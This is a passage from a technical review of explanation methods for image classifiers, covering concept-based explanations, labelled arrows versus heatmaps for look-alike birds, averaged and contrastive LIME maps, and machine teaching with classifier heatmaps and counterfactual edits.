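The tailoring was also less personal than the method allows, because the researchers chose the examples for one imaginary user instead of estimating each participant's knowledge. They had everyone study two of the four classes first so that participants would think like that user. Both groups saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps are better than no heatmaps. Some participants found the explanations more helpful for birds than for road signs, where the heatmap was always a circle over the whole sign, but tailoring had a measurable benefit only for road signs.

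### Sets of concepts that decide a label

Heatmaps give each region a separate value, so they are poor at describing a network that can use either of two cues. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of named concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction the same when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation, as they define it, is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Neither set may contain a superfluous concept.

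If a network recognises a common goldeneye from either the face patch or the white sides, the label has two abductive explanations, {face patch} and {white sides}. It has a single contrastive explanation, {face patch, white sides}, because the label changes only when both are gone. Unlike Miller's, contrastive explanations of this kind explain why the label is "common goldeneye" rather than anything else, without naming a specific alternative such as Barrow's goldeneye.

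The method erases concepts from the network's internal description of the image and leaves the image itself alone. It works as follows:

1. Write a number of captions for each concept, such as "harbour", and run them through CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. The average of the results is a vector $c_i$ that stands for the concept.
2. Translate the classifier's internal features for an image into CLIP's space, giving a vector $z$.
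3. Erase the chosen concepts by changing $z$ so that it has no component along their vectors. One of the three procedures in the paper computes

$$r = z - CG^{+}(C^\top z - t)$$

   where the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, $G = C^\top C$, and $G^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that always exists. The target $t_i$ is zero for an erased concept and $c_i \cdot z$ for one that should stay as it was.
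4. Translate $r$ back, run the classifier's last layers on it and see whether the label has changed.

With 300 concepts, there are far too many combinations to try them all. The algorithms assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction from the original label to another, so they can check any set with a single run. They then count how often each explanation recurs across a group of images, such as all the correctly labelled images of deer.

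The published examples include cues that an auditor would want to know about. For some ships, "harbour" alone was enough for the label, and for some deer, "forest" was. Both are surroundings, like the snow behind the wolves, but these labels were correct. For other deer, the prediction changed when the researchers erased "rack" together with "industrial", a concept that was negatively present in the image. If "rack" stands for antlers, this decision combined a relevant feature of the animal with an irrelevant feature of the scene. A single heatmap or a list of separate concepts could easily miss such a combination.

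These results depend on the translation into CLIP's space and on the list of concepts. Erasing "harbour" may also weaken related concepts such as "water" or "boat", and the three erasure procedures don't always give the same explanations. One procedure changed some networks' predictions before it had erased anything, so the researchers didn't use it for those networks. A cue with no word on the list, such as the style of a letter on an X-ray, cannot appear in any explanation. One image can also have hundreds or thousands of valid explanations. Canizales and colleagues report the most frequent ones, but none of their five research questions is about whether reading them helps people understand the classifier better.

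## Labelled arrows against heatmaps for look-alike birds

An auditor wants to know what a classifier relied on, while a learner wants to know how to identify the bird. Pazzani and colleagues argue that heatmaps do little to help the learner. They reached this view after working with specialists in radiology, ophthalmology and bird identification. In several years of reading medical journals and bird guides, they saw heatmaps used to explain images only in articles about deep learning. Experts use arrows and captions instead.

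### How experts explain an image

Pazzani and colleagues recorded video meetings in which experts explained photographs and X-rays. One birdwatcher identified a plain grey bird as a Bell's vireo. Its legs and bill were thicker than a warbler's, which made it a vireo. It had weak wing bars, a longish tail and faint "spectacles" around the eyes, which are bold in some vireos. The birdwatcher circled each part while describing it. The bird was most likely to be confused with the gray vireo, which the birdwatcher thought lacks the greenish wash on the back, wings and tail.

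A heatmap could reproduce the circles but not the comparisons, which depend on the look-alike species. The thick bill rules out a warbler, and the greenish wash rules out a gray vireo. In another session, a radiologist drew polygons around nodules in a chest X-ray and explained that they were probably metastatic cancer because they were dense, numerous and varied in size. Pazzani and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to include what is important about a region as well as its location.

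These two examples come from a set of interviews that the paper does not analyse in full. In *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) studied radiologists more systematically. Seven attending (fully qualified) radiologists and six residents (still in training) each explained about 12 chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. They spoke as if a colleague had asked for a second opinion, and before each image the researchers told them whether the colleague was an attending, a resident or a medical student.

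The explanations usually moved from the picture towards the diagnosis. The speaker pointed out a region ("this blob") and gave it a technical name, such as "ground-glass opacity", which means a hazy patch. Then came a conclusion about the disease, and sometimes a next step such as ordering a CT scan. Along the way, speakers expressed doubt, mentioned alternatives and gave general advice on reading X-rays. Kaufman and Kirsh counted these elements for each kind of listener:

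| Average per explanation | To an attending radiologist | To a resident | To a medical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Technical names for what is visible | 1.72 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| Help with recognising it | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| Advice on how to read an X-ray | 0.31 | 0.53 | 2.67 |
| Expressions of doubt, weighted by strength | 7.95 | 10.40 | 12.72 |

Students heard about two and a half times as many words as attending radiologists did, but eight times as much help with recognising what was in the picture. They also heard more expressions of doubt, but fewer per word. The doubt could concern any step. A radiologist may be unsure whether a patch is real or a flaw in the image, or sure that it is real but unsure what it means. A classifier output of "COVID-19, 90%" does not separate these two kinds of doubt.

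The listeners were imaginary, and the study did not measure whether real ones would have understood. In *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, a shorter account of the same study, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) hypothesise that AI explanations should follow the same steps as human ones. Experts may explain this way out of habit, so whether their explanations help novices needs a separate test.

### Two networks and two field marks

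Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Birdwatchers use two field marks to tell the bird in the published example from similar species, but each network's Grad-CAM map highlighted only one of them. The researchers do not consider this a fault in Grad-CAM, because training only requires a network to learn one mark that is sufficient to distinguish the species.

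The usual training procedure suggests how this can happen. A classifier typically learns by reducing $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability it gives to the correct class $c$. The derivative of this quantity with respect to the class score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial y^c} = p_c - 1$$

Before the network has learned to tell two species apart, $p_c$ is about 0.5, so each photograph pushes the correct score up with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned one field mark and $p_c$ has risen to 0.98, the strength is only 0.02. The other mark may be just as reliable, but little error remains for it to correct. The starting weights can determine which mark the network learns first.

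If both maps are faithful, each leaves out a mark that a learner needs, because a student who knows only one mark can't identify the bird when that mark is hidden. Pazzani and colleagues would therefore show both marks to users who care more about telling the birds apart than about how a particular network works. That explanation would describe the bird correctly but not either network.

The evidence for this account is thin because it consists of one photograph, and the researchers do not report covering either mark to see whether the scores changed. A heatmap averaged over several networks might highlight both marks, but it still would not show what to look for in them.

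### Ratings from birdwatchers and learning by students

To find out what users prefer, the researchers recruited 21 expert birdwatchers from mailing lists that report rare birds in Southern California. The birdwatchers saw photographs with labelled arrows, as in a field guide, and photographs with Grad-CAM heatmaps. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they agreed that the explanation emphasised the areas they considered important for identification. The median rating was 7 for arrows and 3 for heatmaps. They also rated how much they agreed that they would recommend the explanation to help identify the bird, and the medians were 6.5 for arrows and 2 for heatmaps.

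Birdwatchers clearly preferred the arrows, but their ratings measure plausibility. Agreement with the first statement depends on whether the marked areas match what the birdwatcher already knows, so a faithful map of a network that uses only one of two field marks should get a low rating on that statement. The arrows followed field-guide practice while the heatmaps came from a network, so the heatmaps' low ratings may reflect what the network had learned as well as a dislike of coloured overlays.

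The other experiment measured learning in 336 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, none of them expert birdwatchers. They learned to tell apart the species in three similar-looking pairs, one pair at a time. One pair was the western grebe and Clark's grebe, which are black-and-white waterbirds. The black cap usually extends below the eye on the western grebe and stops above it on Clark's.

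For each photograph, a student guessed the species and then saw the correct answer. One group also saw the correct bird with labelled arrows pointing to its distinguishing features. A second group saw heatmaps over those features, and a third saw only the answer. Students moved on to the next pair once they had identified 9 of the last 10 photographs correctly, and the researchers counted the trials this took.

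For every pair, the median number of trials was significantly lower with arrows than with heatmaps or with the answer alone. Heatmaps and the answer alone did not differ significantly for any pair. These results are stronger evidence than the ratings, because the true species determined what counted as correct and the participants were people who might need such help.

However, the measure is how quickly students reached the criterion. Someone guessing between two species has an 11 in 1,024 chance, or about 1%, of getting at least 9 of any given 10 photographs right. A student who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance. Many students could therefore have reached the criterion before they were reliably right nine times in ten. The paper reports no later test of what they remembered.

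The researchers drew the students' heatmaps by hand to give the format the best possible chance. This made the comparison fairer, since the arrows and the heatmaps marked the same features. But neither format showed what a network had done, so the experiment did not test whether faithful explanations teach less than unfaithful ones. Even these well-placed patches of colour gave the students no measurable advantage. A network's own heatmap could be less useful still if it marked only one of the features or something in the background.

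One possible reason is that even a perfect heatmap would mark the same area on both grebe species, as with the goldeneyes' face patches. A student would still have to work out that the position of the black edge matters, whereas they could read this in a label.

### Whether the arrows or the words helped

Only the arrows had labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pointing from the effect of description. Separating them would require more groups, such as one shown heatmaps with captions and another shown arrows without labels. Research on how people learn to recognise rocks provides some of the missing evidence.

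Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019), in *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, taught people 12 categories of rock. Adding a caption that described each category's key features did not help them classify rocks any better than the picture and name alone. When further experiments linked the same descriptions to the relevant parts of the picture, people did better on rocks they had not seen before, both immediately and after two days. The students who learned birds from heatmaps saw locations without descriptions and also showed no measurable gain, so the combination probably matters.

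Captions can sometimes help. Do and Thomas (2023), in *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, used six pairs of easily confused rocks. For three of the pairs, a simple description separates the two rocks at least partly. For example, breccia contains angular fragments and conglomerate contains rounded ones. When people studied one category at a time, captions raised their scores on new examples of these rocks from 42% to 47%. For the other three pairs, the features in the captions did not separate the rocks well, and scores did not differ significantly (31% without captions and 28% with them).

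Later experiments with these harder pairs showed that captions could raise the scores people predicted for themselves without improving their actual scores, which is another reason to be cautious about ratings. On the easier pairs, mixing the categories instead of showing them one at a time raised scores from 42% to 51% without any captions, a larger gain than the captions produced.

Feature highlighting, which combines descriptions with locations, has limits too. *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning* (Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky, 2022) found that it reliably helped when the rocks were easy to confuse and the highlighted features were highly valid for telling them apart, but not in every other case. Explaining what had caused the features gave no further benefit. Pairs of similar birds with dependable field marks are therefore close to ideal for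 labelled arrows.

Liver ultrasound images are much less suited to labelled arrows. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) trained novices to grade the fat in a liver on a seven-point scale, and detailed annotations in the feedback did not improve their performance. Neighbouring grades differ by degree, so an arrow has less to point to. There is also no objective measure of the right grade, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experts.

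### What users ask for

For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people from the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. One scenario involved using a program that recognises birds to prepare for a biology exam, which would require a short statement on how to tell different birds apart. Participants first said what they would want from the program, then chose and ranked cards that showed different forms of explanation.

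To tell similar birds apart, participants wanted the program to point out the features unique to each bird and show the birds side by side so that they could compare for themselves. They also wanted it to report its confidence. One participant imagined a program reporting 99% confidence in an indigo bunting and 89% in a finch. Softmax probabilities for two competing labels can't both be that high, so users may need help interpreting these figures.

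Side-by-side comparison could also confuse people. One participant said that a card showing two birds with their differences highlighted would help with remembering those differences, but feared remembering the wrong thing because the card showed similar information. Jin and colleagues suggest showing such comparisons only on request. Some participants found written descriptions more exact than pictures, while another complained that a short rule could apply to many other birds. Many wanted text and pictures together, which fits the results with rocks.

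Jin and colleagues made the cards by hand with placeholder content, and the participants did not have to learn any birds. The interviews therefore show what people expect to find useful. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) also used mock-ups, but its 20 interviewees already used Merlin, a bird identification app. Many complained that the heatmaps were too coarse and simply highlighted the bird. They wanted to see a few specific features, like field marks. The favourite of fourteen participants was a display with boxes that matched parts of their photograph to typical parts of the species.

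Some users did find the heatmaps helpful for understanding mistakes. When Merlin labelled a marsh wren as a house wren, one user noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the areas that distinguish wrens, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. Fourteen users hoped that explanations would help them identify birds on their own. One of them warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm learners by making them more likely to believe the error.

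### Explanations that could pass for an expert's

Pazzani and colleagues propose a test based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. An AI system would pass if its explanations were indistinguishable from those of human experts. They contrast this with an earlier Turing test for explanations, in which people had to justify their judgement of a film review by marking three words. In their view, that test made people act like AI systems, when AI systems should act like people.

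They thought in 2022 that their own test might be premature, because existing methods either marked regions without naming them or named features without locating them. As an intermediate step, they suggested asking experts to outline the important regions and measuring the overlap with a heatmap. One measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the expert's region, $B$ is the heatmap's region and the bars stand for area. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a bird has two field marks of equal size and a heatmap covers exactly one of them, the coefficient is $2 \times 1/(2+1)$, or about 0.67. The map loses a third of the marks even if it describes the network perfectly.

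The researchers also took a step towards automatic labels by training a network to predict features, such as a wing bar or a large bill, as well as the species. Grad-CAM could then highlight the region that mattered for the "wing bar" output, which supplies both a location and a name. This didn't require anyone to mark the wing bar's position in the training photographs, only whether one was present. But the map explains the wing-bar output, and the species output may depend on something else. An arrow labelled "wing bar" could therefore be correct about the bird and still give a false reason for the species prediction.

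The main objection to the imitation test is that a program could pass it without consulting the classifier. Given the label "Barrow's goldeneye", the program could look up the species in a field guide and point an arrow at the crescent-shaped patch on the face, and a language model could write fluent text to go with it. The explanation would be just as convincing if the classifier had relied on ripples in the water. A faithful explanation can also fail the test. For the COVID-19 classifiers, a judge would immediately have recognised that one did not come from a radiologist, because no radiologist would cite the letters at the edge of an X-ray.

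Pazzani and colleagues say that heatmaps are unquestionably useful to developers, and perhaps to technical auditors, especially for showing that a classifier has focused on something irrelevant. Their test is meant for explanations that serve users, which they are prepared to separate from explanations of the model. In their driving example, an existing system explains that a car slowed down because the traffic light was red. They suggest that recordings of driving instructors might lead to more useful explanations, such as advice to keep extra distance behind a driver who brakes a lot. A learner may well benefit more from this advice, but it does not explain why the car slowed down.

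This position is reasonable for teaching, as long as the label and field marks are right. The objection is much more serious when a user has to decide whether to accept the label. If a program writes equally good reasons for right and wrong labels, those reasons give no warning of a mistake unless the user can check them against the photograph and see that the patch is round, not crescent-shaped.

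Even for teaching, passing as an expert is an indirect measure of success. The radiologists gave very different explanations to students and to colleagues, so a judge would have to know who the explanation was for. An expert's explanation may also be hard to follow. The bird experiment measured the benefit to students directly, by counting the photographs they needed before they could tell the birds apart.

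## Heatmaps averaged over networks or contrasted between classes

Labelled arrows require someone who already knows the field marks. Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani tried to bring heatmaps closer to expert practice without such labels. They used LIME, which scores each segment of a photograph by how much a class probability depends on it, because its segments often match a part of the bird, such as the bill or an area of the wing. They changed only how they combined the finished maps. One version averages the maps of several networks, and the other subtracts the map for a similar species. They compared LIME with these close variants because comparing very different methods reveals little about why people prefer one.

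### Averaging over 11 networks

The reason for averaging comes from the psychology of categories. The validity of a cue is the probability $P(c \mid f)$ that an object belongs to category $c$ given that it has feature $f$. Corter and Gluck (1992) use wings as an example of a cue for birds. Validity rises as the feature becomes more common in the category and falls as it becomes more common in other categories. In a set of 100 male common goldeneyes and 100 male Barrow's goldeneyes, all 200 birds have a white face patch, so the patch's validity as a cue for the common goldeneye is only 0.5. If the patch looks round on 95 of the common goldeneyes and 5 of the Barrow's goldeneyes, the validity of a round patch is 0.95.

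A species can have several features with high cue validity. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that people consider an object typical of its category when its features have high total cue validity. In discrimination learning, however, a learner can stop once it finds one way to separate a class from the others. Soltani and colleagues regard neural networks as discrimination learners, which would explain why two networks can highlight different field marks on the same bird. A network may also learn an irrelevant cue that other networks do not.

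They therefore trained VGG16 eleven times, made a LIME map for each network and averaged the maps pixel by pixel. Averages over 7 to 15 networks looked similar. In the invented example below, the photograph of a common goldeneye has four regions, and the numbers are LIME's values for "common goldeneye".

| Region | Each of six networks | Each of four networks | One network | Mean of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
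| Face | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Sides | 0 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Rest of the body | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The value for the face is $(6 \times 0.88)/11 = 0.48$. The mean map marks both the face and the sides, although no network used both. The water almost disappears because only one network relied on it. If all the training photographs of common goldeneyes were taken at the same lake, all 11 networks might use the water, and averaging would leave it in the map.

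A high mean shows that many networks used a region, which is not quite the same as cue validity. The sides of a duck cover far more pixels than the face patch, so most networks might learn the sides first even if the patch were the more reliable mark.

### Subtracting the map of a similar species

The other change follows Lipton's distinction between fact and foil. To explain why a bird is a common goldeneye rather than a Barrow's goldeneye, Soltani and colleagues made one LIME map for each species from the same photograph and subtracted the second from the first, pixel by pixel. The foil can be the class with the network's second-highest output. In their experiment, they supplied it themselves. Here is another invented example, this time for a single network:

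| Region | Map for common goldeneye | Map for Barrow's goldeneye | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sides | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Rest of the body | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Water | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

In the ordinary map for the common goldeneye, the rest of the body has the highest value, but it supports both goldeneye species equally, so it cancels in the difference map. There, the face has the highest value because this bird's round patch raises the probability of one species and lowers that of the other.

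Unlike averaging, subtraction does not add field marks that the network failed to learn. If this network had ignored the white sides, the contrastive map would not show them either.

### What the birdwatchers preferred

Soltani and colleagues tested each change on a separate group of expert birdwatchers. The 26 people who compared standard with averaged LIME had a median of 15 years' experience, and the 19 who compared standard with contrasting LIME had a median of 13. Both groups saw 24 photographs of ten species in five easily confused pairs: the two goldeneyes, western and Clark's grebes, eastern and spotted towhees, indigo and lazuli buntings, and black-headed and blue grosbeaks. Each photograph appeared twice, once with each kind of heatmap, which made 48 trials.

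In every trial, participants saw the photograph with the heatmap beside the same photograph without it. They chose one of the ten species and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether the highlighting emphasised the areas they thought important for identification and whether they would recommend it to help identify the bird.

| | Median for "important areas" | Median for "would recommend" | Correct identifications |
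|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIME (first group) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 90.1% |
| Averaged LIME (first group) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 91.3% |
| Standard LIME (second group) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 84.9% |
| Contrasting LIME (second group) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 86.0% |

All four rating increases were statistically significant ($p < 0.001$ for both statements about averaging, and $p = 0.014$ and $p = 0.004$ for contrast). Participants still agreed only mildly with the statements about the improved maps. The birdwatchers who rated labelled arrows agreed more strongly with nearly the same statements, but in a different experiment.

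The differences in accuracy were less than a third of a photograph per person and were not significant. This is unsurprising, since the participants already knew the birds. Some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with where they looked. Soltani and colleagues point out that a birdwatcher can know that face-patch shape distinguishes the goldeneyes and still mix up which species has which shape.

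The experts' preference is still more informative than beginners' would be, because experts can judge whether a heatmap falls on the field marks as well as whether it looks tidy. The higher ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that the new maps agreed better with what birdwatchers know. The ratings don't show that the maps would help anyone learn the birds, or that the maps describe a network more accurately.

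The reason averaging helped is also uncertain. LIME alters copies of the image at random, so two runs on the same network can give different maps. Averaging 11 maps smooths out this randomness as well as the differences between networks. The experiment did not include a comparison with 11 LIME runs on one network, which would have separated the two effects. The experiment also offered little chance to see whether averaging removes background cues, because the training set had 14,380 photographs of 66 species, most networks trained on it had error rates below 2%, and the researchers never saw a map that focused on water or trees.

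### What the combined maps are faithful to

Both changes have a simple interpretation if LIME fits its additive model by ordinary weighted least squares. Let each row of the matrix $Z$ record which segments are visible in one altered copy, with an extra 1 for the constant term. Let $W$ hold the proximity weights and $f_c$ the network's probabilities of class $c$ for all the copies. The fitted values are

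$$w_c = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W f_c$$

Everything in front of $f_c$ depends on the copies and is the same for every class. Subtracting two maps therefore gives

$$w_A - w_B = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W (f_A - f_B)$$

This is exactly the map LIME would produce if it explained the difference between the two probabilities. The equality requires a linear fit, the same altered copies for both classes, and no selection of the best $K$ segments, since LIME might select different segments for each class. With enough random copies, the equality holds approximately even if the copies differ between classes. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that image LIME without segment selection is linear in the model it explains.

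By the same argument, the mean of 11 maps is the map of a classifier whose output is the mean of the 11 networks' probabilities. Soltani and colleagues describe their networks as an ensemble, a group of networks that classify together. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the mean map is as faithful to it as LIME is to a single network. In the first example, hiding the face lowers the ensemble's probability by 0.48, as the mean map shows, but it lowers the probability by 0.88 in six of the networks and has no effect in the other five. The mean map would mislead someone auditing one of these networks, especially the one that relies on the water.

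Whether the maps in the experiment had this interpretation depends on MATLAB's imageLIME function, which produced them. MathWorks' documentation, *imageLIME*, describes two models, and neither meets the conditions. The "linear" option uses lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets some to zero, so it can select different segments for different classes. The default is a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the altered copies according to whether a given segment is visible. Soltani and colleagues do not report which model they used, and MathWorks lists no change to these options since it released the function in 2020.

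Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's can hide a feature that distinguishes them if the heatmaps come from the default tree. MathWorks' *predictorImportance* calculates a segment's importance as the total reduction in squared error from splits on that segment, divided by the number of splits in the tree. This value can't be negative, so the map shows how much a segment matters but not whether it counts for or against the class. In the goldeneye example, the face raises one probability by 0.20 and lowers the other by 0.20. Without their signs the two values are equal, so subtraction removes the face along with the rest of the body, even though the face is the best field mark and the difference map should emphasise it.

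In the extreme case, the network would give all its probability to the two goldeneyes in every altered copy, so that $f_B = 1 - f_A$. Trees fitted to the same copies would then have the same splits for both species, and subtracting one map from the other would leave a blank map. Real maps would not cancel completely, because a network with 66 species will give some probability to other birds when parts of the picture are missing. The birdwatchers preferred the subtracted maps, but if the researchers used the default, those maps might not show how the network told the two species apart.

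One remedy is to explain both classes with a single model. *LIMETREE* (2025) warns that separate models for separate classes may give contradictory evidence, so it fits one tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. Each split applies to all the classes, so a user can see how hiding a segment changes both goldeneye probabilities.

### Contrasts taken directly from a network

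Members of the same research group had already made a contrastive heatmap in a single step, without combining two separate maps. In *Explaining Contrasting Categories*, Pazzani, Feghahati and colleagues (2018) sent a value of +1 for the most likely bird and −1 for the second most likely backwards through one network, which gives the gradient of the difference between the two outputs for each pixel. The important pixels were too scattered to read, so the researchers looked for the windows of the image with the largest changes. For a cerulean warbler, the resulting map highlighted the eye and throat, which helped to distinguish it from a black-throated blue warbler. A map made without the −1 highlighted neither. The paper presents this as early work and reports no test of how often the method finds field marks.

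Softmax can also supply the contrast. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the score $y^c$ with respect to a feature map, the gradient of the probability $p_t$ is

$$p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(g_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\, g_s\Bigr)$$

Each rival's gradient is subtracted in proportion to its share of the remaining probability. When only one rival is plausible, the result is close to a contrast with that rival. LIME also explains probabilities, so an ordinary LIME map is already partly contrastive. If the fit is linear and only two species are plausible, their maps are opposites, so subtracting one from the other only doubles every value.

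Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested the softmax approach with a VGG-16 network trained on CUB, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the top two species looked much alike, whereas maps computed from the probabilities were almost complementary. The researchers then kept only the regions that counted in favour of one species and blurred the rest, changing equal numbers of pixels for both methods. The second species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 28.8% to 46.1% with the regions from ordinary Grad-CAM, and to 75.9% with those from the contrastive version. Unlike the birdwatchers' ratings, this is direct evidence that contrastive maps can locate what a network uses to choose between two similar birds.

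Soltani and colleagues took the idea of subtracting heatmaps from *CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, 2020), which used it only as a baseline. That paper subtracted LIME and Grad-CAM maps with 400 different weights for the rival class, kept the results that moved the network towards the rival, and averaged them. Feghahati and colleagues judged these maps insufficient on handwritten digits. When used to explain why a digit was a 5 rather than a 6, the LIME version showed the gap that would have to close to make it a 6, but it also marked many irrelevant changes.

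Their own method uses a generative network $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture:

1. Find numbers $z_0$ for which $G(z_0)$ closely matches the original image.
2. Find the nearest $z$ at which the classifier considers the two classes equally likely and every other class less likely.
3. Show the difference between the two pictures.

The condition on the other classes stops the search from moving towards a third class. In one test, the researchers put a small grey square in the corner of every training image of an 8. The classifier then recognised only 5% of 8s without the square. To explain why another digit was not an 8, CDeepEx marked the missing square, while LIME and Grad-CAM did not reveal it.

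In another test, a classifier sorted photographs of faces by sex and hair colour with 95% accuracy. CDeepEx marked the eyes as the difference between blonde and dark-haired women. When the researchers lightened the eyes by hand, the network's output moved towards "blonde", but the plotted probabilities changed by only a few percentage points. The eyes were evidently one cue, though the network may also have used hair. Feghahati and colleagues wanted to find the differences that the network used, correct or not, so an explanation based on eye colour is a success by their standard.

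## Teaching people with a classifier's own evidence

Pazzani and colleagues drew the heatmaps for their students by hand, over field marks that were already known. A network can produce its own maps without an expert, so one trained only on species labels could in principle teach people to recognise species that have no field guide.

In machine teaching, a computer system chooses the examples or feedback from which people learn a task. Between 2018 and 2022, four research teams used evidence from image classifiers as the feedback and measured how well people then sorted new pictures. Such experiments are uncommon. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, counted ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance in the main task.

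### Heatmaps of butterflies, retinas and handwriting

Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, used Class Activation Mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. The final layer of the network has a weight $w^k_c$ for each feature map $k$ and class $c$, and the importance of position $j$ in picture $x$ is

$$e(j) = \sum_k w^k_c f^k_j(x) + b_c$$

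where $f^k_j(x)$ is the value of map $k$ at that position and $b_c$ is a constant. The researchers always made the map for the true class. After each answer, learners saw the correct label while the picture alternated with its heatmap every half second.

Their system, EXPLAIN, also chooses which pictures to show. It builds on an earlier method, STRICT, which treats a learner as someone who follows one rule out of a fixed set. The learner keeps a rule $h$ until it gives a wrong answer and then picks another at random. After the pictures in the set $T$, the probability of picking $h$ is proportional to

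$$P(h)\prod_{t\,:\,h\text{ is wrong}} \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha\, h(x_t)\, y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is $+1$ if picture $x_t$ belongs to the class and $-1$ if it does not, $h(x_t)$ is the rule's score for the picture, and $\alpha$ describes how consistently people follow their rules. A rule becomes unlikely if it gives a picture a large score with the wrong sign. The program adds one picture at a time, always the one that most reduces the learner's expected error.

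EXPLAIN multiplies this expression by two more factors for each picture, one that is smaller when the heatmap is clear and one that is smaller when the picture resembles the rest of its class. Both are the same for every rule, so they would cancel if the probabilities were rescaled to add up to one. The published algorithm does not rescale them, so the factors act as a preference for typical pictures with clear maps. A map counts as clear when most of its values are close to 0 or 1, even if it highlights an irrelevant detail. The model does not represent what a learner would see in the map.

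The researchers tested the system with online workers, about 40 for each combination of task and teaching method. The three tasks were telling apart five butterfly species (three of which look much alike), sorting retinal scans into normal eyes and two kinds of disease, and recognising three handwritten Chinese characters. Everyone saw 20 teaching pictures and then 20 new ones without feedback. Guessing would be right 20% of the time on the butterflies and 33% on the other tasks.

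| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, label only | 65.20% | 51.05% | 47.05% |
| Random pictures, label and heatmap | 67.31% | 62.58% | 58.90% |
| STRICT's pictures, label only | 65.00% | 64.63% | 51.91% |
| EXPLAIN's pictures, label and heatmap | 68.33% | 72.38% | 46.35% |

The two methods with random pictures differ only in the heatmaps, so comparing them gives the cleanest test of the heatmaps' effect. Heatmaps raised scores by more than 11 percentage points on the scans and the characters but by only 2 points on the butterflies. With groups of this size, the difference between two butterfly scores has a standard error of at least 2.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The published butterfly maps do highlight real field marks, such as the white spots on the queen's wings, but many learners still confused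 the three similar species at the end. The full system did best on the scans. Mac Aodha and colleagues think the network could produce good maps of them because they are well aligned and have no confusing background.

On the Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did worse than any other method, including random pictures without heatmaps. The fourth picture it selected was a hard example of the character for "grass". It came right after a very different-looking example of the same character, and most learners got it wrong. They also did worse on that character in the final test. Everyone in the EXPLAIN group saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected them all, whereas each learner in the random groups had a different sequence.

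The researchers suspected that the network's measure of similarity between pictures did not match the learners'. They asked 51 online workers to group the characters by appearance, turned the groupings into 414,160 statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C", and built a new set of rules from them. They also inspected all 717 heatmaps by hand and penalised the 128 that did not clearly mark the strokes that distinguish a character. With both changes, EXPLAIN scored 65.44%, compared with 53.06% for STRICT with the same new rules. The researchers did not test the changes separately, so either could account for most of the improvement. Both changes also relied on human work, and identifying the bad maps required someone who knew what a good one should show, which gives up part of the advantage of taking the evidence from a network.

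### The fewest edits that change the label

A heatmap for the true class is the same no matter which mistake the student made. *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition* criticises earlier teaching methods for this and recommends feedback that depends on the student's answer.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) had already built feedback of this kind in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. They start with a query photograph $I$, which the network labels $c$, and a comparison photograph $I'$, which it labels $c'$. They then look for the smallest number of regions of $I$ that they must replace with regions of $I'$ for the network to label the result $c'$.

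They make the replacements in the network's feature maps and leave the pixels alone. The network has two stages: $f$ turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each with a list of features, and $g$ turns the grid into log-probabilities for the classes. In their bird classifier, a VGG-16 network, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 features each. An edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

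where $a$ contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix $P$ rearranges the cells of $I'$, so that any of them can go anywhere in $I$, and $\circ$ multiplies every feature of a cell by its entry in $a$. The minimum-edit problem is to find the $a$ with the fewest ones, together with a suitable $P$, for which $g$ prefers $c'$ to every other class.

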